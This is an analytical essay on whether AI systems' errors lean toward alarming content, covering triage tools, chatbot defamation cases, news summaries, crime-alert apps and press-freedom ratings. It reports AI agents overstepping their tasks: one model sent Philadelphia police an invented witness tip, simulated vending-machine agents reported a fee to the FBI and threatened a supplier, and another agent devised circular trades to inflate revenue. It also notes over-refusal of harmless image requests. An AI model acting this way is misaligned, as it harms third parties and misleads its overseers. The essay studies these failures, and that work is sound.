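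Older symptom checkers show that a tool can over-triage without having learned from text. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four studies of tools that follow fixed rules and learn nothing from text. In the three that measured over-triage, the rate ranged from 8% to 29%. The people who wrote the rules presumably preferred a wasted appointment to a missed emergency. The review found no comparable real-world study of a chatbot based on a language model.

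Some evidence also suggests that post-training makes models overreact to pictures. *MOSSBench* (2024) found that models often refused harmless requests when a picture contained something that merely looked dangerous, such as a replica dinosaur in a zoo exhibit. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests mainly in post-training, so post-training is the likelier source of these refusals.

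Caution doesn't explain everything. ChatGPT Health tended to choose the less urgent option in borderline cases, and GPT-5 Instant would have sent home most of the patients whom the Greek physicians admitted. A uniformly cautious model would not have done either. ChatGPT Health also caught textbook emergencies but missed a less obvious asthma attack, which fits a model that has learned from typical descriptions. Caution about advice alone can't explain why GPT-4 often overestimated disease probabilities even when nobody asked it for advice.

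None of these triage studies compared a base model with its post-trained version. Researchers could give both models the same descriptions and ask each for the probability of a serious condition as well as for advice. They could include worked examples to get usable answers from the base model.

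## Crimes that did not happen: false accusations and a false police tip

Developers have good reason to make a chatbot too cautious about a sore throat. But companies also fear libel suits, so caution should make a chatbot less likely to accuse anyone of a crime. If chatbots still invent crimes too often, cautious post-training is an unlikely cause. The remaining explanations are the training text, the wording of the question, and the possibility that we hear only about the worst errors.

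### Names that appear beside crimes

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, once worked for a banknote-printing subsidiary of the Reserve Bank of Australia. He helped expose bribes paid to foreign officials to win contracts. In 2023 he learned that ChatGPT was describing him as a guilty party who had gone to prison for bribery, though nobody had ever charged him with anything.

Martin Bernklau reported for many years on trials in and around Tübingen, Germany. When he looked himself up in Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, Copilot described him as the offender in cases he had covered, including a child abuse case.

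Both men's names appear near crimes in a lot of text, and a model could learn that association without learning each man's role. Articles about the bribery scandal contain Hood's name along with "bribery", "charged" and "prison", so his name makes those words more likely. Each article may mention that he was the whistleblower in only a single clause. Bernklau's role is even easier to lose, because a byline doesn't explain how the person named is connected to the crime below it, and readers know the connection only by convention.

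The small models that Kauf and colleagues tested were less reliable on who did what to whom when either party could have done it. "Hood reported the executives" and "The executives reported Hood" are both plausible and contain the same words.

A model that has lost a person's role in a crime still has to fill in a role, which need not be that of the offender. Suppose that of every 100 people whose names often appear beside a crime, 60 are offenders and 40 are victims, witnesses, lawyers or reporters. A model that guessed roles at random in those proportions would accuse 24 of the 40 innocent people and clear 24 of the 60 offenders. It would still call 60 people offenders, which is the correct total. In general, if a share *p* of the people are offenders, such a model wrongly accuses a share *p*(1 − *p*) of all the people and wrongly clears the same share, so it doesn't lean toward accusation.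 The people it wrongly accused would have reason to complain, but the offenders it cleared probably wouldn't report the error. A model that always chose the most common role would accuse all 40 innocent people and clear nobody.

If this explanation is right, false accusations should fall mostly on people whose work brings them close to crime, such as judges, defence lawyers and criminologists, and should match the crimes they dealt with. Hood and Bernklau fit on both counts. But they are only two people, and their cases became famous partly because they were ironic. A fairer test would be to ask a model about a few hundred court reporters and a few hundred sports reporters, and compare how often it accused each group.

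The confusion may also have come from search results rather than training. Copilot can search the web and have its model summarise the pages it finds, so Bernklau's own articles may have been in the prompt. Something similar probably happened to Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota. Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar firms, but not Wolf River. If a model mixes up roles while reading search results, the error doesn't depend on how much of its training corpus is about crime.

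### People with no crime in their past or their press

In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed on his behalf in March 2025, the answer was that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children, but the rest was false.

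No article had linked Holmen's name to a murder, so the model could not have confused his role in one. The question "Who is...?" may have contributed, because it suggests that people write about the person. A Norwegian who isn't a politician, an athlete or an artist is most likely to get into the newspapers through a crime or an accident. A murder may therefore have been a reasonable guess about the kind of text in which an unfamiliar Norwegian name appears, even though very few Norwegians are murderers. The Cyc knowledge base made a similar mistake when it concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous. The invented 21-year sentence also fits a Norwegian crime report, since 21 years is the usual maximum there.

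Of the famous accusations, I think this one fits the corpus hypothesis best, because nothing in the question was about crime, but it is only one answer. If a thousand Norwegians had asked ChatGPT the same question and it had falsely told most of them that they were retired footballers or geology professors, we would probably never have heard about it.

In other cases the request itself called for an accusation. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Shimeng Cai, 2026) describes how the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The real suit was a gun-rights group's challenge to the attorney general of Washington State and did not involve Walters. Any invented summary of a legal complaint would contain an accusation, so to show a lean toward drama, we would need to know how often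 real complaints allege embezzlement and how often ChatGPT would have invented a dull contract dispute instead.

The law professor Eugene Volokh made an even more leading request in 2023, when he asked ChatGPT for at least five examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools. One of the examples named Jonathan Turley, a real professor, and cited a Washington Post article that doesn't exist. Because the request was for cases of harassment, any example ChatGPT invented to reach five would have been an accusation.

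Robby Starbuck's case is harder to classify. He is a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, so there is plenty of text about him, much of it hostile. In 2025 he sued Meta because its chatbot had placed him at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and they settled that August. He then sued Google, alleging that its models had falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things, and had made up news stories as sources. The claim about the riot is easy to explain by association, since articles about conservative activists often mention the riot. Association explains the sexual assault claim less well, unless the model was drawing on coverage of scandals about public figures in general.

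### What the courts have decided

The table shows where the main suits stood in December 2026, along with two cases from outside the United States.

| Case | False content | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A complaint accused Walters of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Starbuck committed sexual assault and other misconduct | Survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
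| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The attorney general was suing the company | Back in state court after Google moved it to federal court |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | Taxpayers fund Campact, a campaign group | Interim order against xAI in September 2025 |
| A student v. a chatbot provider, Hangzhou | Facts about a university campus | Court dismissed the claim |

The Georgia court ruled against Walters partly because it found that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Riehl soon established that the accusation was false. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. Someone whose employer or customers did believe a chatbot might therefore still win a similar case. Wolf River says it lost business because customers saw Google's summary.

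Starbuck's success in July 2026 did not require him to prove his allegations, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss asks only whether the plaintiff would have a case if they were true. American public figures usually have to show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This test is hard to apply when no employee read the statement. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses what he calls Starbuck's "sensational" theory for meeting it, in which a Google chatbot allegedly "rats out its maker".

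A chatbot's explanation of its own errors is poor evidence of their cause. The model has no record of how its training led to a particular answer, so when a user asks for a reason, it generates a likely one, which may also be invented. Asking a chatbot why it accused someone of murder therefore wouldn't help settle whether its training data was responsible.

The German and Chinese cases involve much less dramatic errors. In Hamburg, the regional court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating the false claim that Campact lives on taxpayers' money. In Hangzhou, according to Cai, a chatbot gave a student inaccurate information about a campus, repeated it when the student objected, and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The student sued for the money. The court held that the promise did not bind the provider, because an AI is not a legal person. It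 also found that the provider had warned users about errors and taken precautions, and that the student had suffered no harm.

Some lawsuits do concern undramatic inventions, but each needed a plaintiff with something at stake, such as an organisation's reputation or a promise of money. Court records are therefore a poor way to estimate what proportion of inventions are alarming.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

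A more recent case came to light without a victim's complaint. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of misbehaviour that the company found in its own tests and internal work, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its models, had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model filled in the form with an invented witness account. It claimed to have been in the area around the street named on the page and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". It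 asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but submitted the form with the fields for a name and contact details empty.

Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police department found the tip in its records, marked as spam, and confirmed that homicide investigators had never received it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

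The model invented a connection to a real murder that was already on the page. A model that has to make up an example task for a page with a tip form will quite naturally make up a tip, just as it would presumably have made up a leaking tap on a plumber's website. Anthropic reads the case similarly, saying that the model seems only to have been producing example content, without trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

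The corpus may still have influenced the wording. Bot Mutiny reports that the page contained no description of the perpetrator, so the person on the street could not have matched one. "Matching the description" is a stock phrase from crime reports, and the model probably used it because witnesses in such texts usually do. Whisper's "thanks for watching" is similar in that it fits the context but has no basis in the recording.

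The tip is also rather tame, with no named killer, no weapon and only a claim that the writer "may have information". A model with a strong tendency toward drama could have written something far worse. But this is weak evidence against such a tendency, because the ban on entering personal data may have kept the model from naming a suspect.

Anthropic could run a much better test because the exercise used randomly selected pages, whereas the defamation cases are not a random sample. It could collect everything the model wrote into forms, sort the pages by subject, and check whether the text was more alarming than the page it was on. If the model invented burst pipes on plumbers' pages and sightings on pages about murders, the pages would explain the content, but if it reported a gas leak to a plumber or a poisoning to a restaurant, something else would be adding alarm.

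The published incidents can't show whether invented answers lean toward alarming content, because Anthropic was reporting misbehaviour, not sampling text. The company disclosed one other case of this type. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. That case received a fraction of the attention, and an invented question about a shoe shop's opening hours would not have made the news at all.

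### Reporting a two-dollar fee to the FBI

In a well-known simulation from 2025, a model invented a crime, whereas in the Philadelphia case the crime was real and the witness was invented. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could run a vending machine business over many simulated days. Each model worked as an agent, meaning that a program repeatedly passed it the recent history of the business and carried out the actions it chose, such as emailing a supplier or restocking the machine. Each model began with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day.

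In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its attempts to restock failed. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business was closing, and then found that a $2 fee was still leaving its account. The fee was part of the rules, but the model wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the program reminded it to continue with its task, the model answered with notices about federal law and a list of crime statistics, which gave $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack".

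Those figures add up to the $500 starting balance, and $24 is 12 days' fees, so the model did the arithmetic correctly and invented only the crime.

The training text could have contributed to this. People write to the FBI about a charge when they suspect fraud, so in that text a message about unexplained charges to a closed account is usually about wrongdoing. The model's own earlier messages probably had a large effect too. At each step the program gave the model up to 30,000 tokens of history, which by then included emails headed "URGENT" and "FINAL NOTICE". A model that continues text will tend to follow a series of desperate emails with another one. Nobody in the simulation wrote back to explain the fee, and the automatic reminder to continue did not correct the mistake.

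In other runs, similar errors led to very different outcomes. Backlund and Petersson found that the models usually went wrong by misjudging when a delivery had arrived, and the table shows what happened next in five of the runs they describe.

| Model | What it did next |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed the business and reported the daily fee to the FBI |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action |
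| o3-mini | Looked for someone to fix the problem, then failed to use its tools properly for about 1,300 messages |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gave up, writing that it was almost out of money when it had about half its starting balance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gave up, began narrating its own despair as a story, then found the goods and made some sales |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's supplier had in fact sent the goods, but the model had checked its stock only once, before they arrived. It emailed the supplier every day and shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, including $272.50 for the order and $30,500 for "total business destruction".

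Both models that made accusations came from Anthropic. If ordinary internet text were enough to make a model treat a late delivery as a crime, we might expect models from OpenAI and Google to do the same, since large training corpora overlap a good deal. Differences in post-training or luck could explain why they didn't. The benchmark normally used only five runs per model, and the excerpts were chosen because they were striking. The paper introduces Haiku's excerpt as among the "most worrisome" examples.

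Many of the other failures were boring. In another poor run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed its low sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new location. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs ended within a few days without a single sale. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human who tried the task, but set its prices too low to make much money. Few people retell these runs, though we can learn as much from them about how models go wrong as from the letter to the FBI.

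Newer models do better at running simulated businesses, and their reported misconduct is closer to committing a financial crime than to imagining one. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate its revenue or net income, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part.

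### Counting the accusations

People rarely sue over false praise, so it is less likely than a false accusation to become public. If ChatGPT had credited Hood with a medal for bravery, or Bernklau with a prize for journalism, the error might have gone unreported.

Another complaint from noyb, the group that filed Holmen's, illustrates this selection effect. In April 2024, almost a year earlier, noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Both complaints rely on the European rule that personal data must be accurate, but people remember the one about the invented murders.

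Complaints can also change what a model produces afterwards. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood's and Jonathan Turley's. Anyone who tested the chatbot on the famous victims then would have found no accusations, but only because OpenAI had apparently blocked the names.

A count of the crimes in a large random sample of invented biographies would settle the matter, but there doesn't seem to be a published one. The closest study is *FActScore* (2023), in which Sewon Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, split the answers into short statements, and checked each against Wikipedia. Only 58% of ChatGPT's statements had support there. The study didn't record whether the unsupported statements were flattering, dull or defamatory. Someone could sort them that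 way as an easy first look at the question, though it wouldn't cover people like Holmen, who have no Wikipedia page.

If one biography in 1,000 contained an invented crime, researchers would need a new sample of about 3,000 biographies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such crime. They should also ask a neutral question, and include people with no public record as well as people who write about crime or work in the courts.

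Researchers would then need a real-world rate for comparison, which may be higher than most people expect. Shannon and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 8% of American adults had a felony conviction in 2010. If a model invented a felony for 2% of randomly chosen American adults, its biographies would contain a smaller share of felons than the adult population does, though each accusation could still ruin someone's life. But murderers are a very small share of the population, so a model that made 2% of people murderers would overstate their share many times over. Researchers would therefore have to count each type of crime separately.

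Finally, for people who appear in the corpus, researchers could search an open collection of text for each name, record how often it appears near a crime and in what role, and check whether the accusations match those associations. For people who don't appear, they could compare the answers to "Who is...?" and "Write a short biography of my neighbour...". If only the first question, which implies that the person is newsworthy, produced invented crimes, that would suggest that the murders invented about Holmen came partly from the way he asked.

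## News summaries, crime alerts and judgments about countries

Researchers have measured which way models' errors lean in judgments about countries, but not in invented biographies. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, had six models fill in the questionnaire behind the World Press Freedom Index for each of 180 countries. Reporters Without Borders, a group that defends journalists, bases the annual index mostly on experts' answers to 117 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a country's broadcast licensing process is transparent. Answers to each question score from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Because the models answered for every country, the results don't depend on which errors people noticed.

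All six models, tested in early 2025, rated the press as less free than the experts did.

| Model | Average error, in points | Countries rated too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | −5.6 | 71% |
| Mistral | −11.9 | 87% |
| Qwen | −16.0 | 93% |
| Falcon | −16.6 | 89% |
| Gemini | −16.8 | 96% |
| ChatGPT | −16.8 | 97% |

The errors were largest for the freest countries. For every additional 10 points on the index, the models' scores were about 2.5 points further below the index scores, so the gap was about 15 points larger for a country at 90 than for one at 30.

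### Do free countries look worse because they publish more?

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training text. Journalists in free countries can report on censorship and attacks on the press at home, while authoritarian governments suppress such reports. Bad news also spreads further than good news. A model would then learn more about the failings of the Danish press than about those of the Eritrean press. In the text-share formula, *r* would depend on whether the government allows such reporting.

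They didn't count any text, so this is a hypothesis, and their results fit it only partly. ChatGPT rated 97% of countries too low, which must include most of the least free ones. If missing criticism were the main problem, the models should have rated unfree countries too high. Foreign reporting on repressive governments might explain the low ratings, but then censorship at home would protect a country's reputation less than the hypothesis assumes.

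The models' ratings of their developers' home countries fit even less well. ChatGPT and Gemini rated the United States about 8 and 10 points higher than their treatment of other countries would predict, even though American journalists write a great deal about what is wrong with the American press, which should have lowered the ratings. DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index. The scarcity of criticism of the government in Chinese training text could explain DeepSeek's rating, but it can't explain why the American models rated the United States higher than predicted. Loaiza and colleagues suspect that post-training contributes.

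The answer scale may also explain part of the error. A model that avoids extreme answers might pick "Yes, somewhat" where the experts would pick "Yes, completely", which lowers the score by 25 points on a question with five options. If it did this throughout, it would give every very free country 75, which is 17 points too low for a country the experts put at 92 but only 5 points too low for one at 80. The freest countries would be underrated the most, even if the model had learned nothing bad about them. ChatGPT Health's triage advice showed a similar tendency toward the middle. By itself, though, this tendency would have raised the scores of the least free countries, and most of those were too low as well.

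A direct test would be to choose countries with similar index scores and count the articles in an open corpus that criticise how each one treats journalists. If the corpus explanation is right, the models should rate the most criticised countries lowest.

### Democracy: one gloomy model and one rosy one

Weidmann, Faulborn and García found in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* that the direction of error depends on the model. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rate 171 countries on 53 indicators from V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings of democracy. GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries as less democratic than the experts did, while Llama rated 97% as more democratic. The average gap was 0.28 of a step for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama, on scales that mostly have four or five steps.

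The two models erred in different directions, which is some of the best evidence against a general lean toward alarm. Large training corpora overlap so much that the models should have erred in the same direction if the training text alone determined it.

Both models matched the experts almost perfectly on countries where the experts agreed with one another, and erred mainly where the experts disagreed. This is roughly what we would expect if a model uses a default answer when it has little information, as Kang and colleagues' model did on multiple-choice questions. But GPT-4o's default was pessimistic, while Llama's was optimistic. Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the difference from the experts' ratings to about 0.1 of a step.

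Models may also agree with the experts partly because they memorized the experts' scores. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that V-Dem's scores are almost certainly in the training data. Weidmann and colleagues used scores released after their models' training ended, but a country's scores usually change little from year to year, so a model could do well by recalling old ones.

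In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. The best was JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It agreed with the experts better than GPT-4o and Llama had. Their main measures were correlation and exact agreement, neither of which shows whether a model's ratings are too high or too low. For example, a model that rated every country exactly one step too low would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

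### Threatening details in a game of telephone

When a model summarises a story, rather than rating a country from memory, all the facts are in the prompt, so researchers can check which ones it keeps and whether it adds any. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, did this with a method like the children's game of telephone. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten a story, then fed each summary back with the same request until they had three. They ran this chain five times for each experiment.

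In one story, a girl flying to Australia moves up to business class but sits near a man with a nasty cold. ChatGPT kept negative details like the cold about 12 percentage points more often than positive ones. Another experiment used a consumer report on products such as a running shoe. Statements about dangers, such as sprained ankles, stayed in the summaries about 52 percentage points more often than other statements. Most of the loss happened in the first summary, so a single summary would have shown much the same preference.

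One part of the experiment tested for something close to confabulation, rather than whether summaries kept true details. The Australian story included ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, who could be helping her or robbing her. The summaries mostly gave the worse interpretation. A summary that calls the man a thief has invented a crime, so this is a small but direct example of the lean the hypothesis predicts.

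The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested one version of one early chatbot, with one prompt and very few stories. The result about dangers also has an innocent explanation, because the consumer report mentioned a friend who wanted to buy the product, and that friend would want to know about the risk to ankles. In PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023), one of the researchers similarly says that a climber wants a forecast to stress the storm, but a reader of a news summary may not want it to exaggerate threats.

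Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the results to the training text, arguing that a model's biases can come only from there. However, OpenAI had already post-trained ChatGPT using human ratings, and the researchers had no base model to compare it with.

### Later chains drift toward calm

Later experiments have mostly found the opposite drift, though they used different texts and prompts. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through 50-step chains with six models. Rude and hostile language almost disappeared. Positivity stayed about the same when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, but the results tended to be more positive when the models could continue the text or take inspiration from it.

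Perez and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of two models, which none of the triage studies did, and found no very significant difference in how positive or hostile the texts ended up. If post-training were the main source of the cheerfulness, the two versions should have differed more. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers may already have filtered the pretraining text.

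In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) report the strongest drift toward good news. They wrote five versions of a social media post about changing jobs, each expressing a different emotion, and ran each through 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeating the process 100 times. At each step, they asked the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious and 94% of the angry ones were still angry, although both had become somewhat less negative. When they then asked for a version for a human reader, only 27% of the anxious posts stayed anxious, and 55% became mainly hopeful.

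A model that turns a worried post into a hopeful one has added good news the writer didn't supply. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that writing for a person brings out behavior the model learned when it was trained to be helpful. Perez and colleagues' comparison gives less support to that idea, but it used older models and didn't instruct them to write for a person. Neither experiment included news of crimes or disasters, and both scored tone, so a summary could keep every death in a story and still be scored as calmer.

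The drift wasn't always upward. One mostly happy post that contained words like "terrified" as well as "thrilled" ended up slightly negative. In another experiment, on whether a university should host a controversial speaker, people who read the version that had passed through the chain considered safety somewhat more important than those who read the original did.

A summary can also become more alarming when the model drops qualifications. Ghafouri and Ferrara put a 195-word news article about library renovations through the same process. Of the 26 details they tracked, fewer than nine remained on average. Names and places tended to stay, while hedges and supporting evidence disappeared quickly. Losing the hedges would turn a report that police are checking an unconfirmed account of gunfire into a report of gunfire.

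*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models give more weight to the beginning of a text, where news articles usually put the most dramatic facts. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that models' summaries of research tended to make broader claims than the papers did, and that telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse. Errors like these could make news sound worse even if the model's estimate of how common crime is were accurate.

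### Apple's news notifications

The best-known errors in news summaries came from Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices. One feature condensed several notifications from the same app into a line or two, which appeared on the lock screen beside the news organisation's logo. The BBC complained in December 2024, and more errors were reported the following month. The table includes one summary from November 2024.

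| What the summary told users | What had happened |
| --- | --- |
| Luigi Mangione had shot himself | Prosecutors had charged Mangione with shooting dead an insurance executive |
| Benjamin Netanyahu was under arrest | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest |
| Luke Littler had won the world darts championship | Littler had won his semi-final |
| Rafael Nadal had come out as gay | Another tennis player, a Brazilian, had done so |

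In all four cases, the model garbled a real report. It changed who was shot, reported a warrant as an arrest, announced a title win before the final, and replaced one tennis player with another. Nadal's name comes closest to pure invention, unless another notification in the batch mentioned him. The first and last errors resemble the one that called Brian Hood an offender, because the event was real but the model gave the wrong person the role.

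The first two stories were already grave. An arrest would have been bigger news than a warrant, so that error did add drama. It is much less clear that a suspect shooting himself is more alarming than a suspect accused of shooting someone else. The other two errors were not alarming.

News notifications are already a selection of dramatic events, so a model that mixes two of them up will usually produce something dramatic, even if it has no tendency to exaggerate. To test for a lean toward drama, researchers would have to compare each summary with the notifications it was based on. They would also need a random sample of summaries, because one that played down a stabbing would probably have attracted no complaint. Apple suspended notification summaries for news apps in January 2025.

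### Police radio

Several apps use AI to turn police and fire radio into alerts. CrimeRadar, the one with the most publicised errors, monitors emergency radio in the United States, summarises possible incidents, maps them and notifies users nearby. The software can transcribe a word incorrectly, put an incident in the wrong place, miss the context or choose the wrong label.

The clearest mishearing happened in Streetsboro, Ohio, where the app reported shots fired at an elementary school. It had transcribed "fire alarm" as "firearm", according to News 5 Cleveland's *CrimeRadar admits report of shots fired at Streetsboro elementary school*, and the company admitted a serious transcription error. Futurism's *Radio Slop* describes another case, in which the app transcribed "Shop with a Cop", an event where officers take children to buy toys, as "shot with a cop" and issued an alert suggesting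 that someone had shot an officer. The Athol Daily News, summarising a BBC investigation, gives a different account of what seems to be the same case, in Bend, Oregon, where a "man down" alarm went off while an officer was at the event. If that is right, the alert was based on radio traffic that was already alarming rather than on a mishearing.

In December 2025, the app reported that someone had shot a 17-year-old in downtown Columbia, Missouri. Police said the app had transcribed radio traffic from other places, including several other counties (KMIZ, *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report*, 2025). One was "Genevieve County", and KBIA (2025) notes that Missouri has no county of that name, only a Ste. Genevieve County.

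In July, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* (Leh, 2026) reported that an AI-generated alert in Texas had announced an officer shooting that was really a training exercise. Missing context caused the error. A perfect transcript would have been just as frightening, and a person listening without knowing about the exercise might have made the same mistake. In a Minnesota case, the problem seems to be a wrong label. Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation* reports that a man alleges CrimeRadar turned a call to assist an officer into a sex crime.

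In all of these cases the app misread real radio traffic or a real alarm, whereas Whisper wrote words over silence. A learned preference for violent words may still have contributed. "Firearm" and "fire alarm" sound alike, and if "firearm" is more common in the police talk a model has learned from, the model will tend to write "firearm" whenever the sound is unclear. This would be an example of the corpus hypothesis. Researchers could test for it by playing the software noisy recordings of both phrases and counting the errors in each direction. Writing "fire alarm" when a dispatcher says "firearm" could be more dangerous, but it wouldn't send users a false report of a shooting.

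The alerts that make the news are also a poor sample of what the app sends. In *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*, a discussion on a forum for radio enthusiasts, Enforcer52 complained of "useless mundane" medical alerts about leg pain, diarrhoea and nosebleeds. Enforcer52 supplies some of the Texas radio feeds that the app uses and had been monitoring the alerts from them. This is only one person's complaint, but it suggests that much of the output is dull.

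Even a flawless crime-alert app would make a town sound more dangerous than it is, because early radio calls often describe suspicions. KQED's *New App Tracks Crime and Emergencies Near You* explains that the apparent threat can change quickly once police arrive, and that much of the later communication happens by mobile phone or in person. If someone reports a gun over the radio but the discovery that it was a toy is never broadcast, the app will still list a gun. This reporting bias is in the source, so retraining the model wouldn't remove it.

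False alarms can also happen without a language model. KTVZ's *False alarms* describes how PulsePoint, an app that takes its data directly from dispatch centres, twice reported a fire at a new Costco in Bend within 24 hours. Two technical faults caused the false reports.

CrimeRadar removes false posts and reviews its audio processing afterwards, according to the Athol Daily News. Users who open an alert see a notice that AI generated it and that they should check official sources, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents*. Having a person listen to the recording before an alert about a shooting goes out would help more, and would take less than a minute for a short radio call.

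### Chatbots' answers about the news

Audits of chatbots avoid the selection problem because the auditors choose the questions in advance. The largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

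The journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, editorialising and context. They didn't record whether an error made the news more or less alarming.

Outdated answers probably make the news seem less alarming than it is. Some of the chatbots, for example, still named Francis as pope after his death in April 2025. News is largely about change, and many of the changes are deaths, attacks and resignations, which a model will leave out if its information stops before they happen. Invented details could make the news seem either more or less alarming. The 20% of answers with major accuracy problems number more than 500, and a few journalists could sort them by direction in about a week.

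## Legal answers: invented cases and prominent courts

An invented court decision is easier to check than an invented detail in a news story, because published decisions have names, dates and reference numbers. But they are a very selective record of people's disputes. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) followed 102,721 randomly sampled civil cases in federal and state courts across 12 US states. Plaintiffs lost 44% of them and won 22%, and the other 34% settled. The real share of settlements may be higher, because the study counted only those identified in the court record. An earlier study it cites found that about two-thirds of cases settled in two federal districts. Few cases reach trial, and a settlement rarely produces an opinion explaining who was right.

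The cases that do go to trial differ from the rest. In a well-known economic model by Priest and Klein, the two sides go to trial when they disagree enough about the plaintiff's chances to outweigh what they would save by settling. In simplified form, that happens when

(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × sum at stake > joint savings from settling

If settling saves the two sides $50,000 in total, a dispute over $100,000 goes to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 50 percentage points, while a dispute over $5 million goes to trial if they differ by more than one point. Larger cases also cost more to try, which weakens the effect, but the model still suggests that trials overrepresent uncertain disputes and probably large ones.

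High-stakes cases are also more likely to be written about. Parties with a lot at stake have more reason to appeal, appeals courts write opinions, and newspapers cover the biggest verdicts. In criminal law, most American convictions come from guilty pleas, which leave little text, and defendants have more reason to appeal a harsh sentence than a lenient one.

The text-share formula shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 980 of 1,000 injury claims settle for $20,000 each, 10 go to trial and win $500,000 each, and 10 go to trial and win nothing. The average claim brings in $24,600. If people write about 1% of the settlements, half the big awards and a tenth of the defeats, the average among the written cases is about $171,000, and trials make up 38% of them instead of 2%. A model with no other information would therefore overstate how common trials and large awards are, and by the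 same reasoning it would overstate how common harsh sentences are.

The prediction is less certain when the question is who won. Courts write many opinions dismissing weak claims, so a model could also learn to answer that the plaintiff lost.

### Famous cases and famous judges

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of models' errors about court decisions, tests for a lean toward the prominent rather than the dramatic. It sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and put more than 800,000 questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all since replaced. On questions with a checkable answer, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The table shows GPT-4's error rates on four of the questions when the prompt included worked examples.

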